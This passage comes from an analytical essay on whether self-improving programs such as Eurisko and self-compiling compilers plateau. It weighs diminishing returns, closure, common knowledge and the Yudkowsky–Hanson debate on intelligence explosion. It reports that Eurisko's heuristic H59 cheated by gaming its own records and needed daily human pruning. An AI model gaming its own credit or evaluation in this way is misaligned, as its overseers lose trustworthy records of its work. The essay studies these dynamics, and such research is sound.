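Eurisko could also misjudge the evidence without any cheating. Heavy armour made energy guns useless in the war game, but Eurisko attributed their failure to their inability to hit anything at long range. It wrote a heuristic that advised against carrying many weapons that are useless at one of the game's two ranges. Lenat thought this was good advice, although range was not the main reason energy guns failed.

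Eurisko's judgements were most reliable when it had an independent test. In a simulated battle, for example, a fleet won or lost regardless of what Eurisko had recorded about the heuristics used to design it. It was harder to judge how well a heuristic helped find other heuristics, because Eurisko had to rely on its own records of its discoveries.

H59 did not cause the plateau. It appeared early, and Eurisko made most of its discoveries after Lenat dealt with it. But people uncovered the cheating, and Lenat was also removing bad heuristics every day or so. Without this supervision, Eurisko might have stopped improving much sooner.

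### Haase's condition of closure

Haase argued that a discovery program's progress depends on closure, which means that the program must be able to use the concepts it produces as input to the process that produced them. Suppose a program starts with 100 concepts and can combine any two. It can form 10,000 combinations, and then it has to stop unless it can combine those as well. If it can, it can form about 100 million more in the next round. Most will be worthless, and the program will need heuristics to choose among them, but it will not run out of new combinations to try.

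Many of AM's heuristics met this condition. One of them restricted an operation to an interesting subset of its usual inputs. AM applied this heuristic to its own discovery of prime numbers by studying addition restricted to primes. This led it to propose Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

Haase's main example of a heuristic that failed the condition was CANONIZE, which took AM from sets to numbers. CANONIZE started with two tests, one broader than the other, and looked for a standard way of rewriting things so that the narrower test could do the work of the broader one. AM's broader test was whether two lists had the same length, and its narrower test was whether they were equal. CANONIZE needed a function f for which:

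same-length(x, y) is true exactly when equal(f(x), f(y)) is true

It found the function that turns every element of a list into a T, and this function produced the lists Lenat named "Numbers".

AM never used CANONIZE again. Haase explained that CANONIZE could recognize only a few simple relationships between lists, such as having the same elements in a different order. Once AM had replaced all the elements with Ts, CANONIZE could no longer use these relationships. Applying f again would only replace each T with a T, so the list had reached a fixed point, as a compiler does when it has compiled itself.

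There are still many interesting ways to group numbers, such as putting 1, 6 and 11 together because they all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. CANONIZE could not find groups like this because it did not recognize groups in general. It produced only one standard list for each length, and did not record that it had sorted lists into groups by length.

Haase was developing a new program, Cyrano, at MIT to correct this. His initial prototype closely followed Lenat's descriptions of AM and Eurisko and duplicated about half of AM's reported performance. He then redesigned the program around closure. Cyrano stored every concept, whether Haase had supplied it or the program had created it, in a single network that ran from general concepts to specific ones. The same procedures could therefore work on all of them.

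Cyrano's replacement for CANONIZE created the groups themselves, such as the class of all lists with five elements. It also carried operations from the lists to the groups. Joining a list of two elements to a list of three always gives a list of five, so joining lists becomes addition on the groups. The groups were full concepts, and Cyrano could in principle group them again, for instance by their remainders. To avoid useless groupings, it tested each one on a random sample and rejected those whose groups overlapped too much.

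By 1987 Cyrano had not got far enough to show whether this would lead to longer chains of discovery. Haase could only predict that it would find remainders, fractions and other new kinds of number. He said he had only a few speculative ideas about how to choose among the possible ways of forming groups.

Closure can explain why one of AM's most productive heuristics worked only once, but it explains Eurisko less well. Eurisko met Haase's condition when it applied a heuristic to itself and produced 298 variants, but only two of them looked promising. Haase thought closure would keep a program running, but that the program would still need heuristics about heuristics to keep succeeding. Without closure, k must fall to zero once the program has used up its starting material, but having closure doesn't constrain k.

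### The turn to common knowledge

By 1987 Lenat had come to think Eurisko's main problem was how little it knew. He and Feigenbaum thought AM and Eurisko probably had enough methods, but too few initial facts and concepts to use them on. They compared the programs to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees to start a large fire.

The comparison resembles the nuclear pile that Yudkowsky later brought into the debate. A pile that is too small cannot sustain a chain reaction, even though its atoms behave as they would in a larger one. Similarly, Lenat and Feigenbaum expected a program to make discoveries faster the more knowledge it had. On their account, k was low because Eurisko had little knowledge, and the same program with more knowledge might have had a higher k.

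Lenat and Feigenbaum were thinking mainly of what they called "consensus reality", the things that nearly everyone knows and people rarely say, such as that water flows downhill and that people live for a single stretch of time. A program without such knowledge can perform well in its own field but make absurd mistakes just outside it. They imagined a program for diagnosing skin diseases that examines an old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. People avoid such mistakes by using general knowledge or drawing an analogy with another field.

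Lenat had already begun to build a large store of this knowledge through the Cyc project, which he started in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The plan was for people to enter knowledge by hand first. When Cyc knew enough to understand ordinary texts, it would learn faster by reading. It would have to rely on making its own discoveries only after it had caught up with human knowledge, whereas AM and Eurisko had tried to make discoveries from the beginning.

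Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that the first stage would require about a million entries, each describing one concept. One of their calculations used a suggestion by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky that people add about four items an hour to long-term memory, which would give 800,000 items over the roughly 200,000 hours it takes to reach age 21. They expected the work to take about a decade, 200 person-years and $50 million.

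Lenat had partly anticipated this idea in his 1979 draft, where he noted that a programmer could teach AM a concept in a couple of hours or let AM spend far longer discovering it. He thought teaching was almost always the better choice.

Some evidence from Eurisko fits this view. Lenat had given it rules for the most general problem-solving methods, such as generating possible answers and testing them. Few of these rules produced anything useful, and their Worth fell. Eurisko usually did better with a heuristic designed for the situation at hand, which suggests that specific knowledge mattered more than general methods.

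But Eurisko may not have needed common knowledge in particular. It did best in the war game, where Lenat thought its lack of common sense had been an advantage. Many of its known failures, such as replacing AND with OR in the wrong place, came from a lack of knowledge about programs or its own heuristics, so common knowledge would not have prevented them.

A direct test would have been to run Eurisko with knowledge bases of different sizes and compare its hit rates, but nobody seems to have done this. Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because it lacked such follow-up studies.

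Work on Cyc went on for far longer than a decade, and Lenat was still involved in it when he died in 2023, but Cyc never reached the stage of advancing mainly through its own discoveries. Since Cyc was a very different program from Eurisko, its history does not settle what Eurisko would have done with a million more concepts either.

### Running out of things to discover

Eurisko may also have stopped making discoveries because few remained within its reach. The best evidence is that it ran out of ideas to try in the war game, but won again when the 1982 rules opened new loopholes. It was much the same program with many of the same heuristics, so its earlier slowdown probably had more to do with the game than with any decline in its abilities.

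People may already have found most of what Eurisko could discover in elementary mathematics. Lenat also noticed that many of the "new" concepts it created, across all its work, were equivalent to ones it already had, so he had to give it a quick way to check for duplicates.

Relying on a simulator also limited what Eurisko could discover. It could test its ideas about fleets only because Lenat had programmed the game's rules into it, so everything it learned about fleets followed from those rules. Lenat gave the example of a program that studies a simulation based on Newton's physics. It might rediscover Newton's laws, or Joseph-Louis Lagrange's alternative version of them, but it could never discover Einstein's, because no experiment inside the simulation would reveal the effects that Einstein's theory predicts and Newton's doesn't.

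Lenat's requirements ruled out many other subjects. He wanted a field that people had hardly explored, but in which a program could carry out experiments. The study of extraterrestrial life is unexplored but gives a program no way to experiment. Useful discoveries also had to be neither too common nor too rare. Chip design's rate of about one in 500 was suitable. Lenat thought that a rate of one in a billion would have made the task hopeless for a computer of the 1980s, and that a rate of one in five would have made an AI program unnecessary.

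When Eurisko exhausted one subject, it could not start on another on its own. It could divide a subject into smaller ones, and Lenat was trying to get it to invent new games. But even if it learned heuristics that would have worked in many fields, it still depended on people to give it access to those fields, as they had with the war game and chip design.

Depletion does not fully explain why Eurisko stopped improving. Lenat regarded three-dimensional chip design as the most suitable subject he had found, and he did not report that Eurisko was running out of devices to discover. There is also no sign that it had found all the useful heuristics for writing heuristics. Its success rate at finding them was low from the start, which could mean that they were rare or that Eurisko was bad at looking for them.

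### The end of the project

Eurisko also stopped improving because Lenat stopped working on it. In the 1983 paper he looked forward to designing another fleet for that July's tournament, whose new rules would have forced Eurisko to start again. He also wanted to study how a program could tell when its slots no longer suited its heuristics, which might have shown whether the problem that had slowed AM was coming back. Within about a year he had moved to Texas to start Cyc.

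Eurisko relied on daily supervision, so when Lenat left, it had nobody to remove its bad heuristics, repair its code or prepare new subjects for it. He left because he no longer expected learning by discovery to get very far from such a small base of knowledge, so his departure is some evidence that the gains were disappointing. But he did not publish a final run in which Eurisko continued until it found nothing new. The last detailed results come from a period when he was still improving the program himself, and nobody knows how much further it could have gone.

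## Do the plateaus show that self-improvement exhausts itself?

Eurisko's record is too incomplete to show directly whether it had run out of improvements it could make. People who think it plateaued for that reason rely on a more general argument, that the easy gains come first in any process of improvement, leaving the harder ones.

### Why improvements get harder to find

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The first fish caught live near the surface and bite readily, but the rest are warier and live deeper, so each catch takes longer.

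In several industries, research has produced less per dollar over time. For every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields dropped by 15 percent.

Computer chips are the most relevant case, because engineers design new chips on computers that contain older ones. From 1971 to 2014, hardware capacity kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen. Chipmakers kept up the pace only by using far more labour and money. Better chips helped engineers design the next ones, but not by enough to sustain that pace without the extra labour and money.

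AI research has also used up some easy gains from discoveries that researchers can make only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data.

Search spaces also tend to grow exponentially, as they did for Massalin's superoptimizer, so a faster improver can search only slightly further than before.

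### Adding up the rounds

The return on reinvestment, k, turns this argument into arithmetic. If the first round yields a gain of g and each later round yields k times the last gain, the total after n rounds is:

g + gk + gk² + … + gk^(n−1) = g × (1 − k^n) / (1 − k)

When k is below 1, k^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total approaches a ceiling of g / (1 − k). The table shows the total for a first gain of 10.

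| Rounds | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 21 |
| 3 | 10 | 17.5 | 33.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 19.4 | 61.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 19.98 | 159.4 |
| 20 | 10 | just under 20 | 572.7 |

An ordinary compiler belongs in the k = 0 column. The exhaustion view requires only that k eventually falls, so some loops can start with a higher k. Suppose k is 1.1 at first and drops by 0.1 each round. The gains are 10, 11, 11, 9.9, 7.9 and so on, and the total stops at about 61. The first three rounds show no sign of a plateau.

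Shrinking gains do not prove a ceiling, either. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses an example in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If the nth round adds 10/n, the gains are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on. Each is smaller than the last, and the first two match the k = 0.5 column. But the total eventually passes any number you choose, although it takes 12,367 rounds to pass 100. Here k is always below 1 but rises towards it. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited stretch cannot confirm or rule out an explosion.

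In 2013 Yudkowsky described a more pessimistic version of the exhaustion view, the argument for an "intelligence fizzle", without endorsing it. It assumes that most interesting computing tasks require exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. Under that assumption, an AI that invests work w in itself gains log(w). If it adds that gain to its effort and tries again, it gets log(w + log(w)), then log(w + log(w + log(w))), and so on.

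With w = 1,024 and logarithms to base 2, the first result is 10, the second is 10.01402 and the third is 10.01404. The first reinvestment adds 0.014 and the next adds 0.00002, so k is close to 0.001. The compiler that searched under a time limit did better under a similar assumption because its extra speed multiplied its search effort, whereas here the gain is only added to the original effort.

Logarithmic returns can also produce steady progress. A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) describes a machine whose intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. After a time T, its intelligence is roughly proportional to T × log(T), barely faster than linear growth. Doubling the time from 1,000 units to 2,000 multiplies intelligence by about 2.2. This machine never explodes, but it never plateaus either, because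 it keeps doing new work at a slowly rising rate, whereas the fizzling AI repeats the same work with slightly more resources.

### When better software speeds up research

Recent work on AI often models research as a continuous process, using an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much it can do on a given computer, and let R be the amount of research that goes into improving it. Then:

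rate of improvement = c × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, a team needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × R^λ / A^β. If the number of human researchers, R, is fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises.

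Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if better software raises research output faster than the remaining improvements get harder.

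The ratio r = λ / β expresses this condition as a single number. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use it in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to analyse whether AI progress could accelerate through better software alone. They define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. This equals λ / β if research effort has been growing exponentially. When r is above 1, progress accelerates; when r is exactly 1, growth is exponential; and when r is below 1, growth slows down. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which also has its threshold at 1.)

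Eth and Davidson illustrate r with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. A certain number of papers doubles the software's efficiency, so the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. In one version, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and in the other, one and a half times as many. The table continues their example to a fourth doubling.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, slowing case | Months | Papers needed, accelerating case | Months |
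|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Improvements get harder to find in both versions. Progress slows if the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of researchers, which doubles each time, and accelerates if it grows more slowly. If each doubling takes m times as much research as the last, r is log(2) / log(m), or about 0.63 in the slowing case and 1.71 in the accelerating case.

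Even in the slowing case, progress never reaches a plateau. The first ten doublings take about 19 years and make the software a thousand times as efficient. Eth and Davidson also consider an r of 0.7 with a first doubling time of one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. A constant k below 1, as in the earlier table, limits the total improvement that can follow from one gain. An r below 1 doesn't impose that limit, because the AI researchers keep writing papers every month, even after their last improvement has had its full effect.

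In the accelerating case, the software would unrealistically become infinitely efficient after eight months. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress before then, and growth accelerates only while r stays above 1. Thorstad warns against such extrapolation by citing a well-known 1960 model, which projected from the accelerating population growth of the time that the world population would become infinite in 2026. In 2019, the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

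### Chollet's argument from bottlenecks

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists three obstacles besides diminishing returns that could slow the loop: limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as long training runs. The AI researcher François Chollet made bottlenecks like these central to his 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*.

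Chollet argued that nobody needs to speculate about self-improving systems because many already exist. Better manufacturing robots can make better manufacturing robots, larger empires can conquer more territory, and richer investors can earn more money. None of these systems grows without limit. When one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck, and "antagonistic processes" arise in response. Chollet wrote that such systems "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement". Sigmoidal improvement follows an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens.

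Chollet's main example was science, which produces technology, including computers and instruments, that helps scientists do more science. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *François Chollet*, he described science as consuming exponentially more resources while making roughly linear progress. Counts of papers and patents rise exponentially, but he thought they measured how many people work in science rather than how much they discover. He cited work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries. The ratings were roughly flat over time.

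In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky agreed that feedback loops are common, but pointed out that they run at very different speeds and that a nuclear weapon is one too. He also thought that a graph of world economic output disproved the claim that growth is linear or S-shaped. In his view, the economy has kept growing exponentially, instead of "having run out of wheat in 1200 CE", because people notice bottlenecks and find ways around them.

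Yudkowsky accepted that there are physical limits, but did not think this made self-improvement harmless. A supernova's heat is finite, for example, but a fireproof suit would not save anyone near it. He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blamed this on human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified AI.

Jones's equation helps explain why both could point to history. Economic output and the number of researchers have both grown exponentially. If ideas get harder to find, technology can keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. World output therefore counts against Chollet's claim that such systems cannot achieve exponential growth. But it does not show that growth would continue without the extra researchers, and an AI working on its own software would have to supply those itself.

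Yudkowsky's point about going around bottlenecks also depends on whether there is a way around them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine this for AI research, which needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. If extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, an explosion through software alone may be possible. If they cannot, research output has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require each improvement to make the next so much easier that even a fixed team of humans could have caused one. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

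Yudkowsky allows for a partial bottleneck. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast but their computers were no faster, progress might speed up by only a factor of fifty, which would still be a large gain.

### Yampolskiy's limits

Yampolskiy collected theoretical reasons to expect self-improvement to stop. Physics limits how fast any computer can run and how much it can store. Some problems leave no room for improvement once they are solved, such as checkers, where perfect play is already known. No program can solve certain other problems. A system's complexity may also grow faster than its ability to understand itself, so it could lose an early ability to analyse its own design.

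The computer scientist Matt Mahoney showed that if a program rewrites itself n times without outside information, its algorithmic complexity grows by at most about log(n). Algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest description that would reproduce the program. Someone could reproduce the millionth version from just the original program and the number one million, which takes 20 binary digits to write. Yampolskiy infers that such a program could gain very little knowledge.

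But a program with a short description can become very skilled. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human Go players after three days of playing against itself, without studying human games. Mahoney's result limits how much new information an isolated program can contain, but it doesn't limit how well the program can use the information it already has.

Yampolskiy also proposed the RSI (recursive self-improvement) Convergence Theory. If intelligence has an upper limit, self-improving systems with different starting designs should all eventually reach it. Each would then shrink its code to run faster, and they would all arrive at the same smallest program with that level of ability. The prediction fails if intelligence has no upper limit, if several equally short programs reach the maximum, or if the systems specialize in different environments.

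Compilers show a small version of this convergence, since two correct old compilers lead to the same stage 2. Yampolskiy uses the self-applied compiler to illustrate his broader claim that systems with positive feedback always settle into an attractor, which is a set of states they cannot leave. Even if every self-improving system does settle, we can't infer from this how far it will improve first. Yampolskiy thought the limits on improvement were probably very far away, and that a system approaching them would seem superintelligent to people today.

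### What stopped the compiler and Eurisko

The compiler stops because its task is fixed and doesn't include looking for better rules, not because of any of these limits. Stage 3 would still match stage 2 even if the programmers had left out a thousand obvious optimizations. In Thorstad's metaphor, the pond is still full of fish when the compiler stops.

Tadepalli's framework can be used to describe this kind of failure. It replaces the single ratio r with two. The efficiency return measures how much more work AI can do on tasks it has already automated, and the capability return measures how quickly AI takes over tasks that only humans could do. Progress accelerates only if both are above 1, because efficiency gains alone eventually leave the whole process waiting for the human tasks. Self-compilation makes a compiler more efficient but never lets it take over the task of inventing optimizations.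 By analogy, its capability return is zero, even if many optimizations remain to be found.

The evidence of diminishing returns in the history of compilers comes from the work of human programmers, whose optimizations have improved compiled code by only a few percent a year. Those gains would have been the same if no compiler had ever compiled itself.

Eurisko is a less clear case because it did search for better rules. At first it failed to find useful heuristics, but it made progress after people redesigned its slots. That progress showed that there had been more to find, though the early failure could easily have looked like exhaustion.

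This recovery came before Eurisko's best-known successes, so it shows only that the early stall had a cause other than exhaustion. Eurisko had probably run out of good ideas when it later slowed down in the war game, but only those available under one set of rules.

Ord's list of ceilings on self-improvement includes a similar possibility, that the process may stall early because of limitations in the system that started it. For example, Ord would expect some improvement but not an explosion if an AI agent repeatedly redesigned the software around it but could not change its own underlying model. Eurisko was similarly limited, because it could edit its heuristics but never managed to improve the loops that ran them.

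All this is compatible with the exhaustion view. Each way of representing a problem may allow only a limited number of improvements, and a new representation may allow more. Exhaustion would then depend on whether good representations also get harder to find, and Eurisko's record is too limited to show whether they do. The long-run records of drug and chip research still support exhaustion as a general tendency, whatever stopped these two programs.

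## Do the plateaus show that lasting gains need general cognition?

Drug and chip research became less productive even though capable people were doing it. The compiler and Eurisko had to improve themselves with far less ability, and Yudkowsky thinks this is the main reason they plateaued. On this view, plenty of improvements may have remained, but the programs weren't good enough at design to find them.

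### An improver that works on itself

Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement* divides the causes of an invention, such as a new bridge, into five levels. The bridge's design is the object level. The engineer relies on knowledge, such as the theory of gravity, which people gained through metaknowledge, such as the scientific method. Cognition, the basic workings of the human brain, made this possible. The fifth level, metacognition, is natural selection, the process that produced the brain.

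People have made enormous progress in technology, knowledge and method, but with much the same brains throughout. Only evolution has changed the underlying cognitive machinery in humans, whereas an AI might change its own through ordinary work. Suppose a programmer asks an AI to write a better version of the procedure it uses to store and recall memories. If the AI succeeds, it can install the new procedure in itself and start the next task with a better memory.

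Yudkowsky used two historical growth rates to argue that such a loop is unlikely to make steady progress. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors at a constant or slightly rising pace. For example, the step from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens did not take ten times as long as the step from Homo habilis to Homo erectus. Human brains then stayed roughly the same while technology advanced exponentially or slightly faster. Yudkowsky expected that if technology could also improve brains, the improvements would either be too small to lead to others or build on one another very quickly. Steady progress would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he called an "extremely narrow soft takeoff keyhole".

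Whether people can keep up with self-improvement depends on the length of a round as well as on k, the return on reinvestment. With a k of 1.02, the gain per round doubles every 35 rounds. People can keep up with that if a round takes a year, but if it takes an hour, the gain doubles every day and a half. The range of k that gives sustained growth at a manageable pace is therefore narrow for software that can rewrite itself within hours, but much wider if each improvement needs months of experiments.

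Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer short rounds of improvement. In his 2013 paper on the economics of self-improvement, he notes that a gain of 0.1 percent an hour is a far better investment than a hundredfold return in a year, provided the gains can be reinvested, because the hourly gain compounds to more than 6,000-fold over the year. An AI would therefore have good reason to work on its own code before building chip factories.

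Yudkowsky uses the compiler and Eurisko as examples of self-improvement loops that level off. People wrote both programs, and he thinks the programs were so much worse than people at making improvements that they could improve themselves only a little further.

In the same passage, Yudkowsky also attributed the plateaus to the limited number of opportunities for improvement at any given level. Once the programs had used these up, he wrote, they got "extremely sharp diminishing returns".

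Exhaustion of this sort also explains the plateau in Yudkowsky's example of a compiler that searches for optimizations under a time limit. He supposed that the first round makes the compiler 20 percent faster and that a faster compiler finds proportionally more to optimize. The second round then brings the total improvement to 24 percent and the third to 24.8 percent, with a ceiling of 25 percent. Here k is 0.2, and the calculation depends only on how much more the compiler finds by searching further.

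By 2013 Yudkowsky had called the choice between levelling off and taking off the "bottleneck or breakthrough" dichotomy. He allowed for minds on the border that make slow, steady progress, but thought the border need not be wide and such minds would be moving towards a breakthrough. In 2008 he had mentioned two ways the argument could fail. The growth curves might change abruptly beyond the observed range, or deliberate improvement of minds might have diminishing returns that evolution did not. People who hold the exhaustion view would expect the second, and the history of hominid brains cannot rule it out.

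### Between a compiler and von Neumann

Good's argument began with a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Yudkowsky thinks a breakthrough needs far less. The upper limit he proposes is an AI with the ability of John von Neumann, who helped design early computers and made major contributions to mathematics. This AI would think faster than earlier AI designers and work on more problems in parallel. If it could not build something better than itself, people could not either.

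The lower end of his range is an improved optimizing compiler or an improved genetic algorithm, which evolves solutions by random variation and selection. His median guess is that a breakthrough requires much more than either of these, but significantly less than the fast, parallel von Neumann. He says this estimate rests mostly on ignorance. The range is wide, so the threshold is unlikely to lie very close to either end.

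Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or a model of the world, which suggests that lasting gains may not require understanding. By one rough estimate, this took between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms, and Yudkowsky thinks the true figure could be far higher. Natural selection also could never use the intelligence it had produced to design the next generation. Yudkowsky therefore takes seriously the possibility that an AI with less insight than a computer scientist could break through if it searched more efficiently than evolution and used each improvement immediately.

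He also considers the opposite possibility, that mice would do little better than chance at modifying mice. If AI is like this, people would have to keep improving it until it could do computer science itself.

The claim that lasting gains need general cognition is therefore stronger than Yudkowsky's own. Even his upper limit concerns skill at building AIs, and a system with that skill might be excellent at computer science but poor at, for example, manipulating people.

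Yudkowsky also notes that researchers keep building programs that are more intelligent than any that searched as widely before, or that search more widely than any equally intelligent process, and that none has yet produced runaway self-improvement. To weigh these failures, he suggests Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a 1 in n + 2 chance of success after n failures. He does not say how many attempts there have been, but if there were 18, the next would have only a 5 percent chance of success, while the chance that at least one of the next 20 succeeds would be 51 percent.

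The rule treats all the attempts as alike. But a later program that can do some computer science differs from a 1980 compiler, so the early failures may be a poor guide to whether later attempts will succeed.

### Hanson's case for accumulated detail

Hanson published *I Heart Cyc*, which gives his view of Eurisko, on the same day that *Recursive Self-Improvement* appeared. He agreed with Lenat that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that "architecture is overrated". Architecture here means a mind's overall design, as opposed to its knowledge. If knowledge matters more than architecture, an AI that redesigns itself will gain much less than Yudkowsky expects.

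The disagreement was already ten years old. In an email that Yudkowsky's *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998) quotes, Hanson argued that if most progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good at programming AI as the experts. Reaching that level takes years of reading and experience, which suggested to Hanson that most of the important insights are small. Yudkowsky replied with a news report about the biologist Allen Orr, who had challenged the theory that evolution works through many tiny mutations.

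Hanson applied the same idea to tools in one of the first posts in his collected debate with Yudkowsky. He doubted that Engelbart's team would have done much better even if it had seen a demonstration of modern software. An effective tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A small team, or a single AI, would have to find all of them on its own.

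*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces Hanson's later list of 15 reasons to doubt that one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. One is that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to performance in 60 years of AI research. Another is that brains resemble cities and economies, in which overall design matters less than "a mass of capable detail". A reader objected that the research Hanson cited was much less conclusive than his wording suggested.

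Yudkowsky answered by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two have similar brains and share most of their DNA, but nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. Yudkowsky concluded that facts are useless without the right machinery to process them, and that Cyc, Lenat's later store of common knowledge, had much less of that machinery than a chimpanzee. Hanson's list includes a different explanation, that people surpassed other primates mainly by sharing culture. A small difference between brains could have had a huge effect if it was just enough to let people learn from one another and accumulate knowledge.

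Cyc could have provided a test. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate's predictions, quotes Hanson's expectation that serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge was nearly as important as Lenat thought. One of Hanson's readers replied in 2008 that no large independent project had done so. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc knew a lot but still didn't learn fast. He suggested that it might need more content, or that Lenat had chosen the wrong content or format.

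Cyc's slow learning counts against the simplest form of Hanson's view, since adding knowledge to the program did not make it learn quickly. But Hanson's two explanations let him keep the general idea, much as Yudkowsky can always say that a program that levelled off was not intelligent enough.

The two views are also easier to combine than they appear in the debate. In notes on a 2016 conversation with Hanson, Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organization, thought a few insights were more likely to help an AI quickly learn how to improve in many areas than to make it good at them directly. In that case, the finished system might contain as much detail as Hanson expects, but a small set of learning methods would have produced it. Eurisko lacked both good enough methods and enough knowledge, so no one can tell from its plateau which it needed more.

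A comment on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] I Heart CYC* suggests that AIs may have learned slowly simply because computers were too weak. Faster computers would have let Eurisko try more heuristics in a day, but they would not have raised the share that were useful or stopped it from rewarding the wrong heuristics.

### Programmers and their tools

Tim Tyler, a programmer who has worked on tools for reorganizing code, rejects the idea that self-improvement starts at a particular threshold. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, he points out that software already does much of the work of programming. When he started, he wrote machine code for a computer with 32 kilobytes of memory, most of which the screen used, and spent much of his time saving space. Compilers and other software now do that work. Other tools reorganize code without changing what it does, look for errors and run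 tests.

Each of these tools contains a little knowledge of how to change a program safely. In an exchange with Yudkowsky's readers, Tyler said he had seen no sudden gains in this kind of software, only thousands or even millions of tiny steps. He therefore doubted that insight is something a machine either has or lacks. A reader replied that people had written the code for every step.

The reply is correct, but Tyler would count those people as part of the system. His essay describes people and machines as a single intelligent system that already redesigns itself. Engineers use computers to design better computers, and programmers use compilers to build better compilers. Seen this way, self-compilation is one small step in a loop that has been running for decades.

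Yudkowsky objected to calling all of this recursive self-improvement. He thought inventing agriculture, which frees some people to become inventors, was too different from rewriting one's own code to predict one from the other. He also distinguished a tool's general usefulness from its value for making the next tool. A computer might make an office worker much more productive, but it contributes to the self-improvement loop only to the extent that it helps people build better computers.

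Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a common account by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in which the feedback loop may begin once programmers build an AI that is better than humans at designing AI. Tyler expects a more gradual change, in which programs write a growing share of the code and people review it less and less often, so progress would already be fast by the time people stopped taking part.

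Tyler's *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) makes a similar point about computer speeds. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper includes a deliberately naive calculation in which computers double in speed every 18 months while human researchers work at a constant speed. If the researchers then run on the computers themselves, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after takes 4.5, and speeds become infinite after 36 months. Tyler objected that researchers never worked at a constant speed. Education, software and the computers themselves had already been helping engineers, so the 18-month figure includes some feedback.

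The share of the work left to people limits how short the doublings can get. Suppose people do half the work in the first 18-month doubling, always at the same speed, and computers do the rest at a speed that doubles each time. The doublings take 18 months, 13.5, 11.3, 10.1 and so on, but never less than 9, because the human half still takes 9 months. If people did only 10 percent of the work, the minimum would be 1.8 months, and if they did 1 percent, it would be about five days.

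People could therefore withdraw gradually and still cause a sudden acceleration near the end. Cutting their share from 50 percent to 40 percent lowers the minimum by a fifth, while cutting it from 10 percent to 1 percent lowers it by nine-tenths. Tyler may be right that machines take over the work in small steps, and Yudkowsky that the last steps matter most. The example assumes that each doubling requires the same amount of work, which the record of chip research contradicts.

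Investment can also keep a loop going, even if the machines do not understand themselves. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall predicted that once AI began to work, its success would attract money and talent, which would produce more success. Aviation grew this way after the Wright brothers demonstrated their aircraft in France.

The loop of people and tools has lasted much longer than Eurisko's, but this does not settle why Eurisko stopped. People have general cognition, so we would expect their loop to last if Yudkowsky's explanation is right. But they also have the large and growing store of shared knowledge that Hanson's explanation requires.

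### Does "general cognition" explain the plateaus?

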